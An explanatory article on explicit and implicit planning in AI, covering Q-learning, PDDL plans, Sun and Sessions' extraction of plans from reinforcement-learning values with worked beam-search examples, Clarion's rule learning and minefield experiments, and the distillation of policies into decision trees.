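# Explicit plans from neural reinforcement learning, and planning by language models

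## What makes a plan explicit or implicit?

Planning means choosing what to do by considering beforehand where the possible actions would lead. Two branches of artificial intelligence build systems that make long series of decisions to reach a goal, but they treat planning very differently. Automated planning starts from a description of the available actions and searches for a course of action that reaches the goal. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, gradually changing its behaviour to collect more rewards. *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (Núñez-Molina, Mesejo and Fernández-Olivares, 2023) describes the two as long-standing rival approaches with separate histories and argues for combining them.

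A planning program outputs its plan as a readable list, while a neural network trained by reward usually outputs only its next action. Between 1998 and 2000, Ron Sun and Chad Sessions worked on extracting readable plans from such networks. More recently, researchers have searched for plans in the internal activity of game-playing networks, and language models now write plans in ordinary prose. Whether any of these systems has a plan, and what kind, depends on how a few terms are defined, and the definitions vary between fields.

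### States, rewards and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that chooses actions in an environment. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. After the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over the long run, with later rewards counting for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step late and 0.81 if it comes two steps late. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state, and in current systems a neural network often computes it.

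Many methods reach a good policy by way of Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well from then on. Q-learning, which dates from 1989, begins with arbitrary guesses and corrects one of them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and landed in state s′. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The bracketed term is the gap between the old estimate and one based on more information, and the step size α sets how much of that gap the update closes.

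In a simple example, an agent steps left or right along a corridor of three squares, A, B and C, with a goal just to the right of C. It receives 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for every other step, and all its Q-values start at zero. With a step size α = 0.5 and a discount factor γ = 0.9, the first walk from A to the goal changes only the value of stepping right from C, which rises to 0.5. On the second walk, the update at B uses that 0.5, and the value of stepping right from B rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The third walk raises the value at A. After enough practice, the values of stepping right settle at 0.81 in A, 0.9 in B and 1 in C, all higher than the values of stepping left. Q-values stored in a table are proven to converge to the correct values, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. For problems too large for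 a table, deep Q-learning uses a neural network instead.

### Acting well without a plan

The trained agent walks straight to the goal without planning the route. In A it compares 0.81 with 0.729 and steps right, and nothing in that comparison refers to B, to C or to the goal. Training has already built the later reward into these values, one update at a time, so the agent only has to look them up when it acts. The table alone is not enough to work out the agent's second step. Q-learning is model-free, meaning that it never learns which state an action leads to, so the table does not record that B lies to the right of A. If someone blocks the corridor, the old values stay in place until the agent has bumped into the wall often enough to lower them.

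A policy may come out of planning and still contain no plan. Dyna, an early algorithm that Núñez-Molina and colleagues use as an illustration, learns a model of its environment and trains its Q-values on both simulated and real steps. When it acts, it takes the action with the highest learned value, without planning. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, does search through possible continuations before each move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) consider only decision-time planning, where the agent works out consequences when it must choose an action. They leave aside background planning, the kind Dyna does.

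### A plan in symbols

In automated planning the plan itself is the product. The standard notation is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which dates from 1998, when planning researchers needed a common format for a competition between their programs. A PDDL description has one part for the actions and how they change the world, and another for the particular objects, starting state and goal. Suppose a robot stands in a hall with a key and must get into a locked office. Two actions suffice:

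```
(:action unlock
  :precondition (and (in-hall) (has-key))
  :effect (unlocked))

(:action enter
  :precondition (and (in-hall) (unlocked))
  :effect (and (in-office) (not (in-hall))))
```

The starting state is (in-hall) and (has-key), and the goal is (in-office). A classical planner, a program that searches such descriptions for a sequence of actions, returns "unlock, enter". Anyone can check this plan by hand. The robot cannot enter at the start because (unlocked) does not hold. It can unlock because it is in the hall and has the key. The conditions for entering then hold, and entering achieves the goal. Finding a plan can be far harder than checking one. In general, the problem is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists widely believe that no fast method can solve such problems. But once a plan exists, another program can verify it, carry it out or reject it without access to the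 planner that made it.

"Unlock, enter" is an open-loop plan, a fixed sequence that the robot carries out without checking the results along the way. According to Núñez-Molina and colleagues, such a sequence can replace a policy only if there is a single starting state, the policy picks one definite action in each state, and every action has one certain outcome. Every run then follows the same path, so storing the actions along that path is enough.

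If the lock sometimes jams, those conditions no longer hold. A conditional plan handles this by branching on what the robot observes: unlock; if the door is now unlocked, enter; otherwise turn the key again. The robot can also follow an open-loop plan and replace it when it fails. FF-Replan, one of the planners in the review, treats each possible outcome of an action as a separate action it can choose, plans on that optimistic assumption, and replans as soon as execution goes wrong.

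A conditional plan with a branch for every outcome gives an action for each state the robot might reach, so it covers the same states as what the review calls a partial policy. Coverage alone therefore does not distinguish plans from policies. The corridor's Q-table has an action for every square but, unlike the two-step plan for the office, does not record what follows each action.

### Text as a plan

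A language model is a neural network trained to predict how a text continues. It takes in text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the string and repeats the computation on the longer string. The text it has already written is therefore part of its input. If the early tokens spell out "unlock the door, then go in", every later token can depend on them. *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems* (Sypherd, 2024) describes prompting methods that rely on this: the model first generates a plan, which then conditions the text that carries it out. A person can also correct the written plan, or another program can execute it. Unlike PDDL, prose does not give each step a fixed meaning, so a program cannot check "go in" mechanically until somebody has specified what it requires and what it changes.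 Later tokens can depend on the written plan, but they do not have to. A model's written reasoning or plan is faithful to the extent that it reflects what really determines the model's behaviour.

### Three meanings of "implicit" and "explicit"

Cognitive scientists, interpretability researchers and the builders of language-model agents each define implicit and explicit planning differently. This explains some of the apparent disagreement about whether neural networks plan.

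Sun (2024), in *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, uses "implicit" and "explicit" for two kinds of mental process. Implicit processes are roughly the unconscious, intuitive ones, and neural networks are the natural way to model them. Explicit processes are roughly the conscious, deliberate ones, which manipulate symbols and follow rules, and Sun includes "explicit planning" among them. Clarion, his own model of the mind, has a level for each. He classes language models as implicit. People acquire intuition through a great deal of repeated experience, he argues, and training on text gives a model the same. The model then produces its sentences a word at a time, much as a person voices a hunch without choosing the words beforehand. Sun grants that language models have some symbolic abilities, and that instructions can make them work differently "to some limited extent".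 But human intuition also has limited symbolic abilities, so he thinks implicit processing is enough to explain what the models do.

This argument has two weak points. It assumes that the models' symbolic abilities are limited, which was true at the time but is not true of later models. It also compares the model to a person speaking without preparation, based on how the output looks. A network can produce one word at a time and still hold a plan for the whole sentence in its internal state, and only examining that state could show whether it does.

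Interpretability research studies what goes on inside trained networks. In this field, a plan is explicit if it appears in the network's visible output and implicit if it is held in the activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. An implicit plan in this sense can still be orderly. Not all researchers in the field use the terms this way. Bush and colleagues call the plans they look for "internal" and keep "explicit" for machinery that designers have built in. AlphaZero has an explicit model of its game and an explicit search procedure. Its successor MuZero learns the model but keeps the search. The DRC agent (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a recurrent network that runs several rounds of computation before each move in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, has no explicit model or search procedure. Núñez-Molina and colleagues nevertheless list DRC among the networks that learn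 both a model of the environment and a way of planning with it. The two classifications are compatible if any model DRC has is in its learned weights and was not built in by designers.

Builders of language-model agents, programs in which a language model works through a task with the help of tools, use the terms more practically. As Sypherd records their usage, planning is implicit when the model repeatedly decides on the next step until the task is done. It is explicit when the model first sets out a plan of several steps, which further calls to the model then carry out and perhaps revise. Implicit planning suits settings that change or that the agent sees only in part, such as a web page. Sypherd says that it relies on the idea that the model maintains an internal plan and reveals it one step at a time. Builders treat this idea as a working assumption, but for interpretability researchers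 it is a hypothesis to test, since the agent might equally be reacting to each page as it comes.

Sypherd classifies planning as implicit when a model writes a plan and executes it within a single response, as with the prompting method Plan-and-Solve, even though the written plan is explicit in the ordinary sense. The reason for this classification is also practical. The model can't get feedback from the world between writing the plan and executing it, and Sypherd advises against the method for complex tasks. The table applies the three usages to some typical cases.

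| Case | Neural or symbolic process (Sun) | Activations or output (interpretability) | Stepwise or plan first (Sypherd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A game-playing network holds a plan in its activations | implicit | implicit | does not apply |
| A language model picks one step at a time and writes no plan | implicit | implicit, if there is a plan at all | implicit |
| A language model writes a plan and executes it in the same response | implicit | explicit | implicit |
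| A language model writes a plan and later calls execute it | implicit | explicit | explicit |
| A classical planner returns "unlock, enter" | explicit | explicit | explicit |

The rows for written plans are the hardest to classify, because Sun's contrast depends on the process that produced the plan, while the interpretability researcher's depends on where the plan can be read. The second is easier to check by inspection, and it gives workable definitions. A plan is a representation of future actions or subgoals that exists before the system carries them out and can guide its actions. The plan is explicit if it consists of discrete symbols or words that someone can read, check and pass to another system. It is implicit if it exists in a network's activations and the output does not state it. On these definitions, a neural network can produce an explicit plan. An explicit plan may still be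 a bad one, and the system may not follow it.

### When does a system plan?

Reinforcement learning used to answer this by pointing to the machinery. An agent planned if it consulted a model of its environment in order to pick the actions with the best predicted long-term results. That rules out every model-free network by definition, whatever happens inside it. Bush and colleagues therefore drop the demand for an explicit model and keep the demand for prediction. They take plans to be sequences of possible future actions, and set three conditions for an agent that plans:

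1. It forms plans.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

Bush and colleagues point out that this is close to older definitions. In classical AI, planning is a search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and neuroscientists describe it as selecting actions by how desirable their outcomes are.

The corridor agent fails the first condition. Its Q-values predict something about consequences, but each concerns a single action and compresses the whole future into one number. The word "sequences" in the condition excludes what could loosely be called a one-step plan. Without some such restriction, every agent with a value estimate would count as a planner. A machine that always runs the same stored routine fails the second condition. It has a sequence and acts on it, but never predicts how the routine will turn out or compares it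 with anything else. A language model that writes a sensible plan and then does something unrelated to it fails the third.

If a network doesn't write out its plans, researchers can look for them with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a chosen property, such as a future move, from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activations to encode a different plan, then check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. Written plans allow a cruder version of this experiment, since anyone can edit the text and let the model continue.

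Evaluation is the hardest of the three to establish. A network that drops a blocked route for a longer open one seems to have compared them. Bush and colleagues give such examples from Sokoban, but they describe them as suggestive and base their firmer claims on interventions. Language models add a further complication, because a sentence such as "that would not work, so try the other door" may report a real evaluation or may merely resemble the many texts in which people write this way.

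## How can an explicit plan be extracted from a learned policy?

The corridor agent's Q-table ranks the actions in each square but doesn't record where they lead. Turning such a table, or the neural network that replaces it, into a readable plan takes further work after training. Ron Sun and Chad Sessions published a method for this in several papers between 1998 and 2000, the longest of which is *Learning Plans without a priori Knowledge* (2000). An agent first learns by trial and error how to act. A search program then uses the learned values to put together a sequence of actions, which is the plan.

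### Planning with supplied knowledge

The title refers to Sun and Sessions' objection that probabilistic planners, which handle actions with uncertain outcomes, needed substantial domain knowledge before they could plan. Reinforcement learning needed none, but it produced only a policy, which they call a reactive plan.

*An Algorithm for Probabilistic Planning* (Kushmerick, Hanks and Weld, 1994) presents a planner called Buridan, which illustrates how much knowledge the programmer had to supply. In the paper's example, a robot has to pick up a block with a gripper that may be wet. The programmer tells Buridan that the gripper starts out dry with probability 0.7, that picking up the block works 95% of the time with a dry gripper and 50% of the time with a wet one, and that drying the gripper works 80% of the time. The programmer also requires the plan to succeed with probability at least 0.9.

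Buridan starts from an empty plan and adds the pickup action, because no other action leaves the robot holding the block. It then calculates how likely this one-step plan is to succeed by following the probabilities forward through the action, which is called temporal projection. The probability that the gripper is dry and the pickup works is 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, and the probability that the gripper is wet and the pickup still works is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The total, 0.815, is below the threshold, so the plan needs improvement. The description of the pickup action lists a dry gripper as a condition that makes success more likely, so Buridan inserts the drying action before the pickup. This raises the probability that the gripper is dry to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.94, and the two-step plan succeeds with probability 0.94 × 0.95 + 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.923.

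In this example, Kushmerick and colleagues have Buridan make the right choice at every step, but they note that real problems take considerable search. The symbolic descriptions narrow that search by showing which actions could bring about a given condition. An agent that has learned only Q-values lacks these descriptions, so Sun and Sessions use the Q-value of each action in each state to decide where to search.

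### The two stages

Sun and Sessions extract a plan in two stages. In the first, the agent learns a policy and its values, either by reinforcement learning or by dynamic programming, which computes the same kind of values by sweeping repeatedly over all the states. The second stage is a beam search guided by the learned values, which "performs temporal projection in a restricted fashion". They examine several variants of the extraction step, all based on this search. Their conference paper *Learning to plan probabilistically from neural networks* (1998) describes the same two stages.

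On his academic web page, Sun calls the extracted plans "open-loop policies" intended for explicit reasoning about plans. In *Knowledge extraction from reinforcement learning* (1999), he wrote that extraction can improve the learning itself and makes its results more usable. The first benefit applies mainly to a related method that extracts rules, so the main reason to extract whole plans is usability. A person can check a list of actions before a robot carries it out, and the robot can carry it out without its sensors.

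The search is necessary because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. With four actions to choose from, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, sequences of ten steps. According to Richard Sutton, who designed the Dyna algorithm, one advantage of dynamic programming is that it does not have to consider all these sequences. It assigns values to states and actions, which are far fewer. Plan extraction has to consider sequences again, and a beam search limits how many by keeping only a fixed number of partial sequences at each step, called the width of the beam. With a width of 10 and four actions, it examines at most 40 extensions per step and 400 over ten steps.

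Sun and Sessions do not spell out their variants in the papers' abstracts, but a basic search of this kind runs as follows:

1. Begin with an empty sequence and the start state, which has probability 1.
2. Extend every sequence in the beam by each available action.
3. Project each extended sequence forward, to find how likely the agent is to be in each state after it.
4. Score each sequence by the learned values of the states where the agent might now be, weighted by their probabilities.
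5. Keep the best-scoring sequences, up to the width of the beam, and discard the others.
6. Repeat from step 2 until a sequence reaches the goal with sufficient probability, or until the sequences reach a maximum length.

If b(s) is the probability of being in state s before action a, the projection in step 3 is

b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) P(s′ | s, a)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. The score in step 4 is

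score = Σₛ′ b′(s′) V(s′)

where V(s′) is the highest Q-value available in s′. The goal itself counts as 1 and a failed state as 0.

Projection can also take a lot of computation. Kushmerick and colleagues point out that in some domains the number of states with a non-zero probability grows exponentially with the length of the plan, and that calculating a plan's chance of success is NP-hard in general. To limit this computation, a search program may drop weak sequences and ignore unlikely outcomes of the sequences it keeps.

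### An example with five actions

An invented example shows what such a search finds and what it can miss. An agent starts in state S. Action a takes it to M with probability 0.8 and to N with probability 0.2, while action b always takes it to P. In M, action c always reaches the goal. In N, action d reaches it with probability 0.9, and in P, action e reaches it with probability 0.95. Every other action fails and ends the episode. The reward is 1 at the goal, and the discount factor is 0.9.

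After enough training, the best actions in M, N and P have Q-values of 1, 0.9 and 0.95. The values in S follow from these:

Q(S, a) = 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.882

Q(S, b) = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855

Under the policy, the agent takes a, sees whether it is in M or N, and then takes c or d to match, so it reaches the goal 98% of the time. An open-loop plan fixes the second action before the agent knows which state the first one led to.

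| Plan | Calculation | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| a, c | 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |
| a, d | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| b, e | 1 × 0.95 | 0.95 |
| a, then c in M or d in N | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.98 |

The best open-loop plan is "b, e", but a beam search of width one never finds it. After one step, the sequence "a" has a score of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98 and the sequence "b" has a score of 0.95. The search keeps only the higher-scoring sequence, so it discards "b". It then extends "a" in every possible way and returns "a, c", which fails one time in five. With a width of two, the search keeps both sequences after the first step and returns "b, e" after the second, because it scores 0.95 and "a, c" scores 0.80.

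The arithmetic is correct at every point, and so are the Q-values. The trouble is that Q-learning computes the value of a for an agent that will look around before its next move, and the search uses that value to rank plans for an agent that won't. The two quantities differ in the order of two operations:

with looking: Σₛ′ P(s′ | S, a) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) = 0.98

without looking: maxₐ′ Σₛ′ P(s′ | S, a) Q(s′, a′) = 0.80

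In the upper line the agent chooses the best action separately for each state it might reach, while in the lower line it chooses one action for all of them. The lower value cannot exceed the upper, and the two are equal when a single action is best in all of those states. After b the agent can be in only one state, so the two values are equal.

Scoring the partial sequences by the lower formula fixes the error in this example. The score of "a" drops to 0.80 and "b" stays at 0.95, so even a beam of width one correctly keeps "b". In longer problems the fix is only partial, because Q(s′, a′) is itself the value for an agent that continues to observe the state after taking a′, so the same error recurs one step later.

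Discounting can also make the learned values favour a less reliable plan. Suppose one route reaches the goal in a single step with probability 0.9, and another takes three steps but never fails. With a discount factor of 0.9 applied to each step after the first, their values are 0.9 and 0.81. The learned values therefore favour the short route, although a user who wants the most reliable plan would choose the long one.

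### What can such a search guarantee?

Sun and Sessions report "some completeness and soundness results" and demonstrate the method on examples in several domains. The abstract gives neither the conditions of the theorems nor any success rates, but Buridan illustrates both terms for a probabilistic planner. Kushmerick and colleagues prove that it is sound, meaning that any plan it returns meets the threshold, and complete, meaning that it can find such a plan if one exists.

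In *Learning Linear Ranking Functions for Beam Search with Application to Planning*, Xu, Fern and Yoon describe beam search as a way to keep large searches tractable by giving up guarantees of completeness and optimality. In the example above, with a threshold of 0.9, the beam of width one misses a plan that qualifies. A completeness theorem for beam search therefore needs a condition, such as a wide enough beam.

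No single beam width is enough for every problem. If the agent has ten copies of action a, each leading to its own pair of states like M and N, all ten score 0.98 and fill a beam of width ten, so b drops out again. A beam of width eleven would keep b, but an eleventh copy of a would exclude it.

A search that never permanently discards an option can do better than a beam search. If the Q-values are accurate, no open-loop plan can earn more discounted reward than they indicate, as the two formulas show, so the search can treat each score as an upper limit. After finding a, c with 0.80, it would return to b, whose limit is still 0.95, and find b, e. This search is slower and takes more memory than a beam search, and the upper limit is no longer guaranteed if a neural network's estimate for b is too low.

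Xu and colleagues instead train a ranking function specifically for the search, so that a narrow beam performs nearly as well as an unrestricted search. In the example, such a function would only need to rank "b" above "a". Q-values, by contrast, are trained to choose the next action for an agent that can see, and are used to rank blind plans for convenience.

Soundness depends on how the projection treats ignored outcomes. Suppose the program ignores N because it is unlikely and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The plan a, c then appears certain to succeed, so the program accepts it at a threshold of 0.9, although it works only 80% of the time. Without rescaling, the program calculates a success probability of 0.80 and rejects the plan. If the transition probabilities are right, ignoring outcomes without rescaling can make the program underestimate a plan's chance of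 success but never overestimate it.

### Carrying out the plan

The plan b, e is better than a, c only if the agent carries out its plan blindly, which many later systems don't do. AIhub's *sequence modeling solutions for reinforcement learning problems* (2022) describes a loop in which a program searches a model for a good sequence of actions, carries out only the beginning of it, checks the new state and searches again. Beam search is one of the search methods it considers.

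This loop reverses the ranking in the example. The beam of width one returns a, c, and the agent takes a. If it lands in N, the next search starts there and returns d, so the agent reaches the goal 98% of the time. The wider beam returns b, e, so the agent takes b and, from P, reaches the goal at most 95% of the time. An agent that replans therefore does better by following the Q-values than by using the wider search.

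Whether to extract an open-loop plan therefore depends on how difficult it is to observe. In this problem, observing improves performance by three percentage points. If a robot's camera is slow or unreliable, it might be reasonable to give up that improvement so that the robot's operators know every action in advance.

A conditional plan avoids the sacrifice, and it is easy to obtain once the transition probabilities are known. The program follows the policy from S and writes down the chosen action for each outcome: take a, then take c in M or d in N. This requires no search because the policy already specifies the actions. However, the plan can be very long. If every action has two possible outcomes and no two branches lead to the same state, a plan ten steps long ends in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 branches, which would be tedious to check by hand.

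Szita, Takács and Lőrincz propose a compromise called plannable reinforcement learning. Their program finds the nearly deterministic parts of the world, builds a simple model of them and searches it for macro-actions, which are short sequences of actions that the agent can treat as single actions. Elsewhere the agent relies on ordinary reinforcement learning. In the example, b would qualify but a would not. Open-loop plans do the least harm in the nearly deterministic parts, because an agent that can predict the results of its actions gains little from observing them.

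### Where do the transition probabilities come from?

Projecting a plan requires knowing where each action leads, and the finished Q-values don't determine this. Suppose that action a led to M with probability 0.6 and to P with probability 0.4, and never to N. Its Q-value would be 0.9 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.95) = 0.882, the same as before. Every other Q-value and the policy would also stay the same, but the plan a, c would succeed 60% of the time instead of 80%.

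Extracting a plan from a learned policy requires adding a dynamics model, which predicts the result of each action, and an inference engine, which searches that model for a plan. According to *Pure Planning to Pure Policies and In Between with a Recursive Tree Planner* (2024), a robot that has learned only a policy lacks both.

The abstracts of Sun and Sessions's 1998 and 2000 papers do not state how they obtain the probabilities. They do rule out domain-specific prior knowledge, which would seem to include a hand-written table of probabilities. The obvious alternative is to count. If the agent has tried a in S fifty times and landed in M on forty of them, it estimates the probability of that transition as 0.8. Q-learning already goes through these transitions and then discards them, so keeping a tally adds little work. Learning a model in this way was already an established idea, as in Sutton's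 Dyna, which learns one while it acts.

Estimates based on counts are least reliable in states the policy rarely visits. The trained agent in the example prefers a, so it visits P only when it explores. If it has tried e there twenty times, one more or one fewer failure changes the estimate for b, e by five percentage points, more than the difference between 0.95 and 0.98. The search may well return the route on which the agent has the least data.

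### Do the plans emerge from the network?

Plans emerge from reinforcement learning in this method in the sense that nobody wrote them and the agent started with no knowledge of the domain. But the example is evidence against the stronger claim that the network was already planning and that extraction makes its plan visible. The policy takes a, while the best open-loop plan, b, e, starts with an action that the trained agent never chooses when it follows its policy, so the plan doesn't describe what the agent was going to do.

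The search program can also extract a plan from the corridor agent, which does not plan. Given the agent's Q-table and a record of which squares are adjacent, the program returns "right, right, right". This time the plan matches the agent's behaviour perfectly. Extraction gives the same kind of result whether or not the agent had a plan, so its success is not evidence that the agent had one.

A further check is to replace the learned values with random numbers. In the five-action example, a beam of width five can hold every one-step sequence, so it discards nothing after the first step. At the second step, the projection alone determines which plan is most likely to reach the goal. The program therefore returns b, e even if the values come from an untrained network. Learned values matter when the beam is narrow compared with the number of sequences, as it is in any problem of realistic size,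 because they then determine which plans the program considers. The search still forms the sequences and predicts their consequences. To find out whether a network does any of this itself, researchers have to look inside it, as Bush and colleagues did with the DRC agent.

Sun would probably reply that he does not need the claim this objection disputes. The method was a response to planners like Buridan, where a person has to supply the knowledge. In *Beyond simple rule extraction* (2000), he presents the extraction of plans and rules as a step towards a general framework for getting from subsymbolic to symbolic knowledge, in a system that learns both kinds on its own. For that purpose, the knowledge in the plan must be learned rather than supplied, but the network need not ever have held the plan as a sequence. Similarly, when someone adds up a shop's daily takings, the total comes from the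 shop's records even though it was not written down in them.

The reply explains where the knowledge comes from but doesn't address the objection about planning. How much it covers depends on the source of the transition probabilities. If the agent estimated them from its own experience, then it learned all the domain knowledge in the plan except the states, actions and reward that any reinforcement learner starts with. If a programmer supplied them, the learned values only made the search faster, and the plan's correctness depends on the same sort of knowledge that Buridan requires.

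## Where do the rules and symbols of such a plan come from?

The plan "unlock, enter" is readable because a person chose its vocabulary in advance, naming the two actions and the facts that connect them, such as (unlocked). In the five-action example, someone also divided the world into the states S, M, N and P before the agent started. A robot, however, starts with camera images and joint angles, none of which are labelled "unlocked". Methods for building symbolic knowledge differ in how much of this vocabulary they learn and how much a programmer supplies.

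### Rules from successful steps

Sun and his collaborators extracted single rules as well as whole plans. *A Bottom-Up Model of Skill Learning* (Sun, Merrill and Peterson, 1998) describes how their model, Clarion, extracts rules. Its bottom level is a neural network that computes Q-values from sensor readings, and its top level is a set of rules, each of which recommends an action under some condition. The network learns first, and Clarion then extracts rules from the network's successful actions. Most models of skill learning at the time assumed instead that a learner begins with explicit instructions and practises until they become automatic.

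The procedure, called Rule-Extraction-Refinement, runs after every step. Suppose the agent took action a in state x, received reward r and reached state y. It builds a new rule if no existing rule covers the step and

r + γ max_b Q(y, b) − Q(x, a) > threshold

The agent builds a rule from a step when the bracketed term in the Q-learning update, which measures how much better the step turned out than the network expected, exceeds a threshold. The rule's condition lists the exact current value of every input, so at first the rule applies only to identical situations. In the corridor, with a threshold of 0.1, the first step from C to the goal scores 1, so the agent builds the rule "in C, step right". On the second walk, the step from B scores 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and produces another rule.

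This test measures surprise, so it is reliable only during learning. Once the corridor's Q-values have settled, every step scores zero, whether left or right. Sun, Peterson and Merrill (1996), in *Bottom-up Skill Learning in Reactive Sequential Decision Tasks*, used three tests in successive phases of training: the immediate reward, then the surprise term, and finally whether the action's Q-value is close to the highest in that state. The last test still works after learning has finished. In B, it accepts a step right, worth 0.9, and can reject a step left, worth 0.729.

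The agent then refines its rules. For each condition, and for slightly altered versions of it, the agent counts how often the action had a positive result (PM) and a negative one (NM). It compares two conditions A and B for the same action by their information gain:

IG(A, B) = log₂ [(PM(A) + 1) / (PM(A) + NM(A) + 2)] − log₂ [(PM(B) + 1) / (PM(B) + NM(B) + 2)]

Each fraction is a success rate calculated after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so a single lucky trial counts as 2/3 instead of 100%. Suppose the rule "if a mine is close ahead, turn left" has 7 successes and 1 failure, while the match-all rule, which turns left in every situation, has 9 of each. The fractions are 8/10 and 10/20, so the first rule's gain over the match-all rule is log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68.

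If this gain is above a threshold, the agent tries to expand the rule by allowing one more value of one input, such as a mine at medium distance. Suppose the wider condition has 10 successes and 1 failure. Its fraction is 11/13, or about 0.85, which is higher than 0.8, so the agent adopts the wider condition. If the gain over the match-all rule is below a second threshold, the agent tries to shrink the condition by removing a value. It deletes a rule that can no longer match anything.

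Both levels contribute to each action's score, w₁v + w₂q, where v is 1 if a rule recommends the action and 0 otherwise, and q is the action's Q-value. The agent then chooses at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, stepping right from B scores 0.2 + 0.72 = 0.92 and stepping left scores 0.58. Without the rule, the scores would be 0.72 and 0.58, so the rule makes the agent more decisive where the Q-values are close.

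Like the corridor's Q-table, Clarion's rules leave out what happens next, so they are a policy written in symbols and not yet a plan.

### Navigating a minefield

Sun and his collaborators tested Clarion on a simulated submarine that has to cross a minefield within 200 steps. Seven sonar gauges show how close the mines are in directions from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right, and other gauges show the fuel and the target's distance and direction. The layout changes every time. They found in 1996 that, with ten mines and 500 training episodes, Q-learning alone reached the target 38.1 times on average, while four versions of Clarion reached it between 254 and 302 times.

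Building the rules helped much more consistently than refining them through expansion and shrinking. Refinement raised the number of successes from 279 to 301 when the rules had a weight of 10%, but lowered it from 302 to 254 when they had a weight of 20%.

The same researchers also trained agents for 60 episodes in a small maze and then moved them to a larger one. The agents could sense only what was immediately in front of them and to their left and right. The table gives the average number of moves to the goal for Q-learning and for a version of Clarion that followed its rules on 80% of the steps where one applied.

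| System in control | First maze | Larger maze |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | 149 | 1,681 |
| Clarion, both levels | 11 | 492 |
| Clarion, rules only | 13 | 234 |
| Clarion, network only | 36 | 1,290 |

In the first maze, the two levels together did slightly better than the rules alone. In the larger maze, the rules did better without the network, which suggests that the rules were what transferred. Training lasted only sixty episodes, so the experiment is better evidence about the speed of learning than about how well Q-learning would eventually do.

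In 1998, Sun and colleagues compared Clarion with people on a harder version with 60 mines, using ten people and ten runs of the model in each experiment. To vary how much people relied on explicit thinking, they had some comment on replays of their own attempts and others listen for words of a certain category while steering. Commenting improved performance, and the listening task made it worse. But too much commenting was harmful. People who commented on 15 of their 25 episodes succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 33% for ordinary commenting. Clarion showed the same pattern, and its learning curves had correlations of 0.82 to 0.91 with the human ones.

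The match is weaker evidence than these correlations suggest. Clarion cannot comment on a replay, so the researchers simulated each condition by changing the thresholds for learning rules. They lowered the thresholds for commenting, lowered them further for excessive commenting, and raised them for the second task. They had psychological reasons for the direction of most of these changes, but they didn't base the size on any independent measurement. They also changed their explanation of commenting. In *A Summary of Skill Learning Using A Bottom-Up Model*, Sun, Merrill and Peterson (1997) attributed much of the effect of commenting to rehearsal, simulated it by replaying past episodes, and got a correlation of 0.84. A year later they attributed the effect mainly to rule learning. Any two curves that rise with practice will correlate to some extent. Stronger evidence for the model is that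 its results fell within the standard error of the human data in the three conditions they compared.

Clarion learns which combinations of sensor readings matter, but its designers chose the readings. A rule can combine "mine close ahead" with "target to the left" because the submarine has a gauge for each. A human navigator might think of a gap between two mines. Clarion can approximate a gap by listing sonar values, but it cannot define "gap" as a new term and use it in other rules.

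### Turning a finished network into a tree or a program

Clarion produces rules while its network is still learning. Distillation instead trains a simpler model to imitate a network that is already fully trained. This is a popular way to explain what an agent does. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 88 works that produce an interpretable policy, most often a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests on the inputs that ends in an action.

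Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER, which works as follows:

1. The trained network plays, and the program records each state with the network's action.
2. The program trains a tree on a sample of these records.
3. The tree plays, and the program records what the network would have done in each state the tree reaches.
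4. The program adds these records to the others, trains a new tree and repeats. At the end it keeps the best tree.

The third step is needed because an imperfect tree reaches states that the network never visits, and there it most needs guidance. DAgger, an earlier algorithm, already included this step. VIPER also uses the network's Q-values, sampling each state in proportion to the difference in value between its best and worst actions. In the corridor this difference is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 in C and 0.81 − 0.729 = 0.081 in A, so C appears in the training data more than twice as often as A. The tree therefore uses its limited size for the states where a mistake loses the most reward. Bastani and colleagues got trees about a tenth the size of DAgger's.

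With fewer than 1,000 nodes, the trees matched the networks' perfect scores on Atari Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart). However, the Pong tree worked from a symbolic description of the game rather than the pixels on the screen. The programmers supplied the variables, and the method learned which values to test them against.

The main benefit is that a program can check a tree for errors much more easily than it can check a network. For the simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues had a solver search the permitted starting states for one from which the tree would lose the ball, and it found one. After they made the paddle slightly longer, the solver proved that the tree never loses. They could not attempt this proof for Atari Pong because they did not have the rules for how the game moves from one state to the next.

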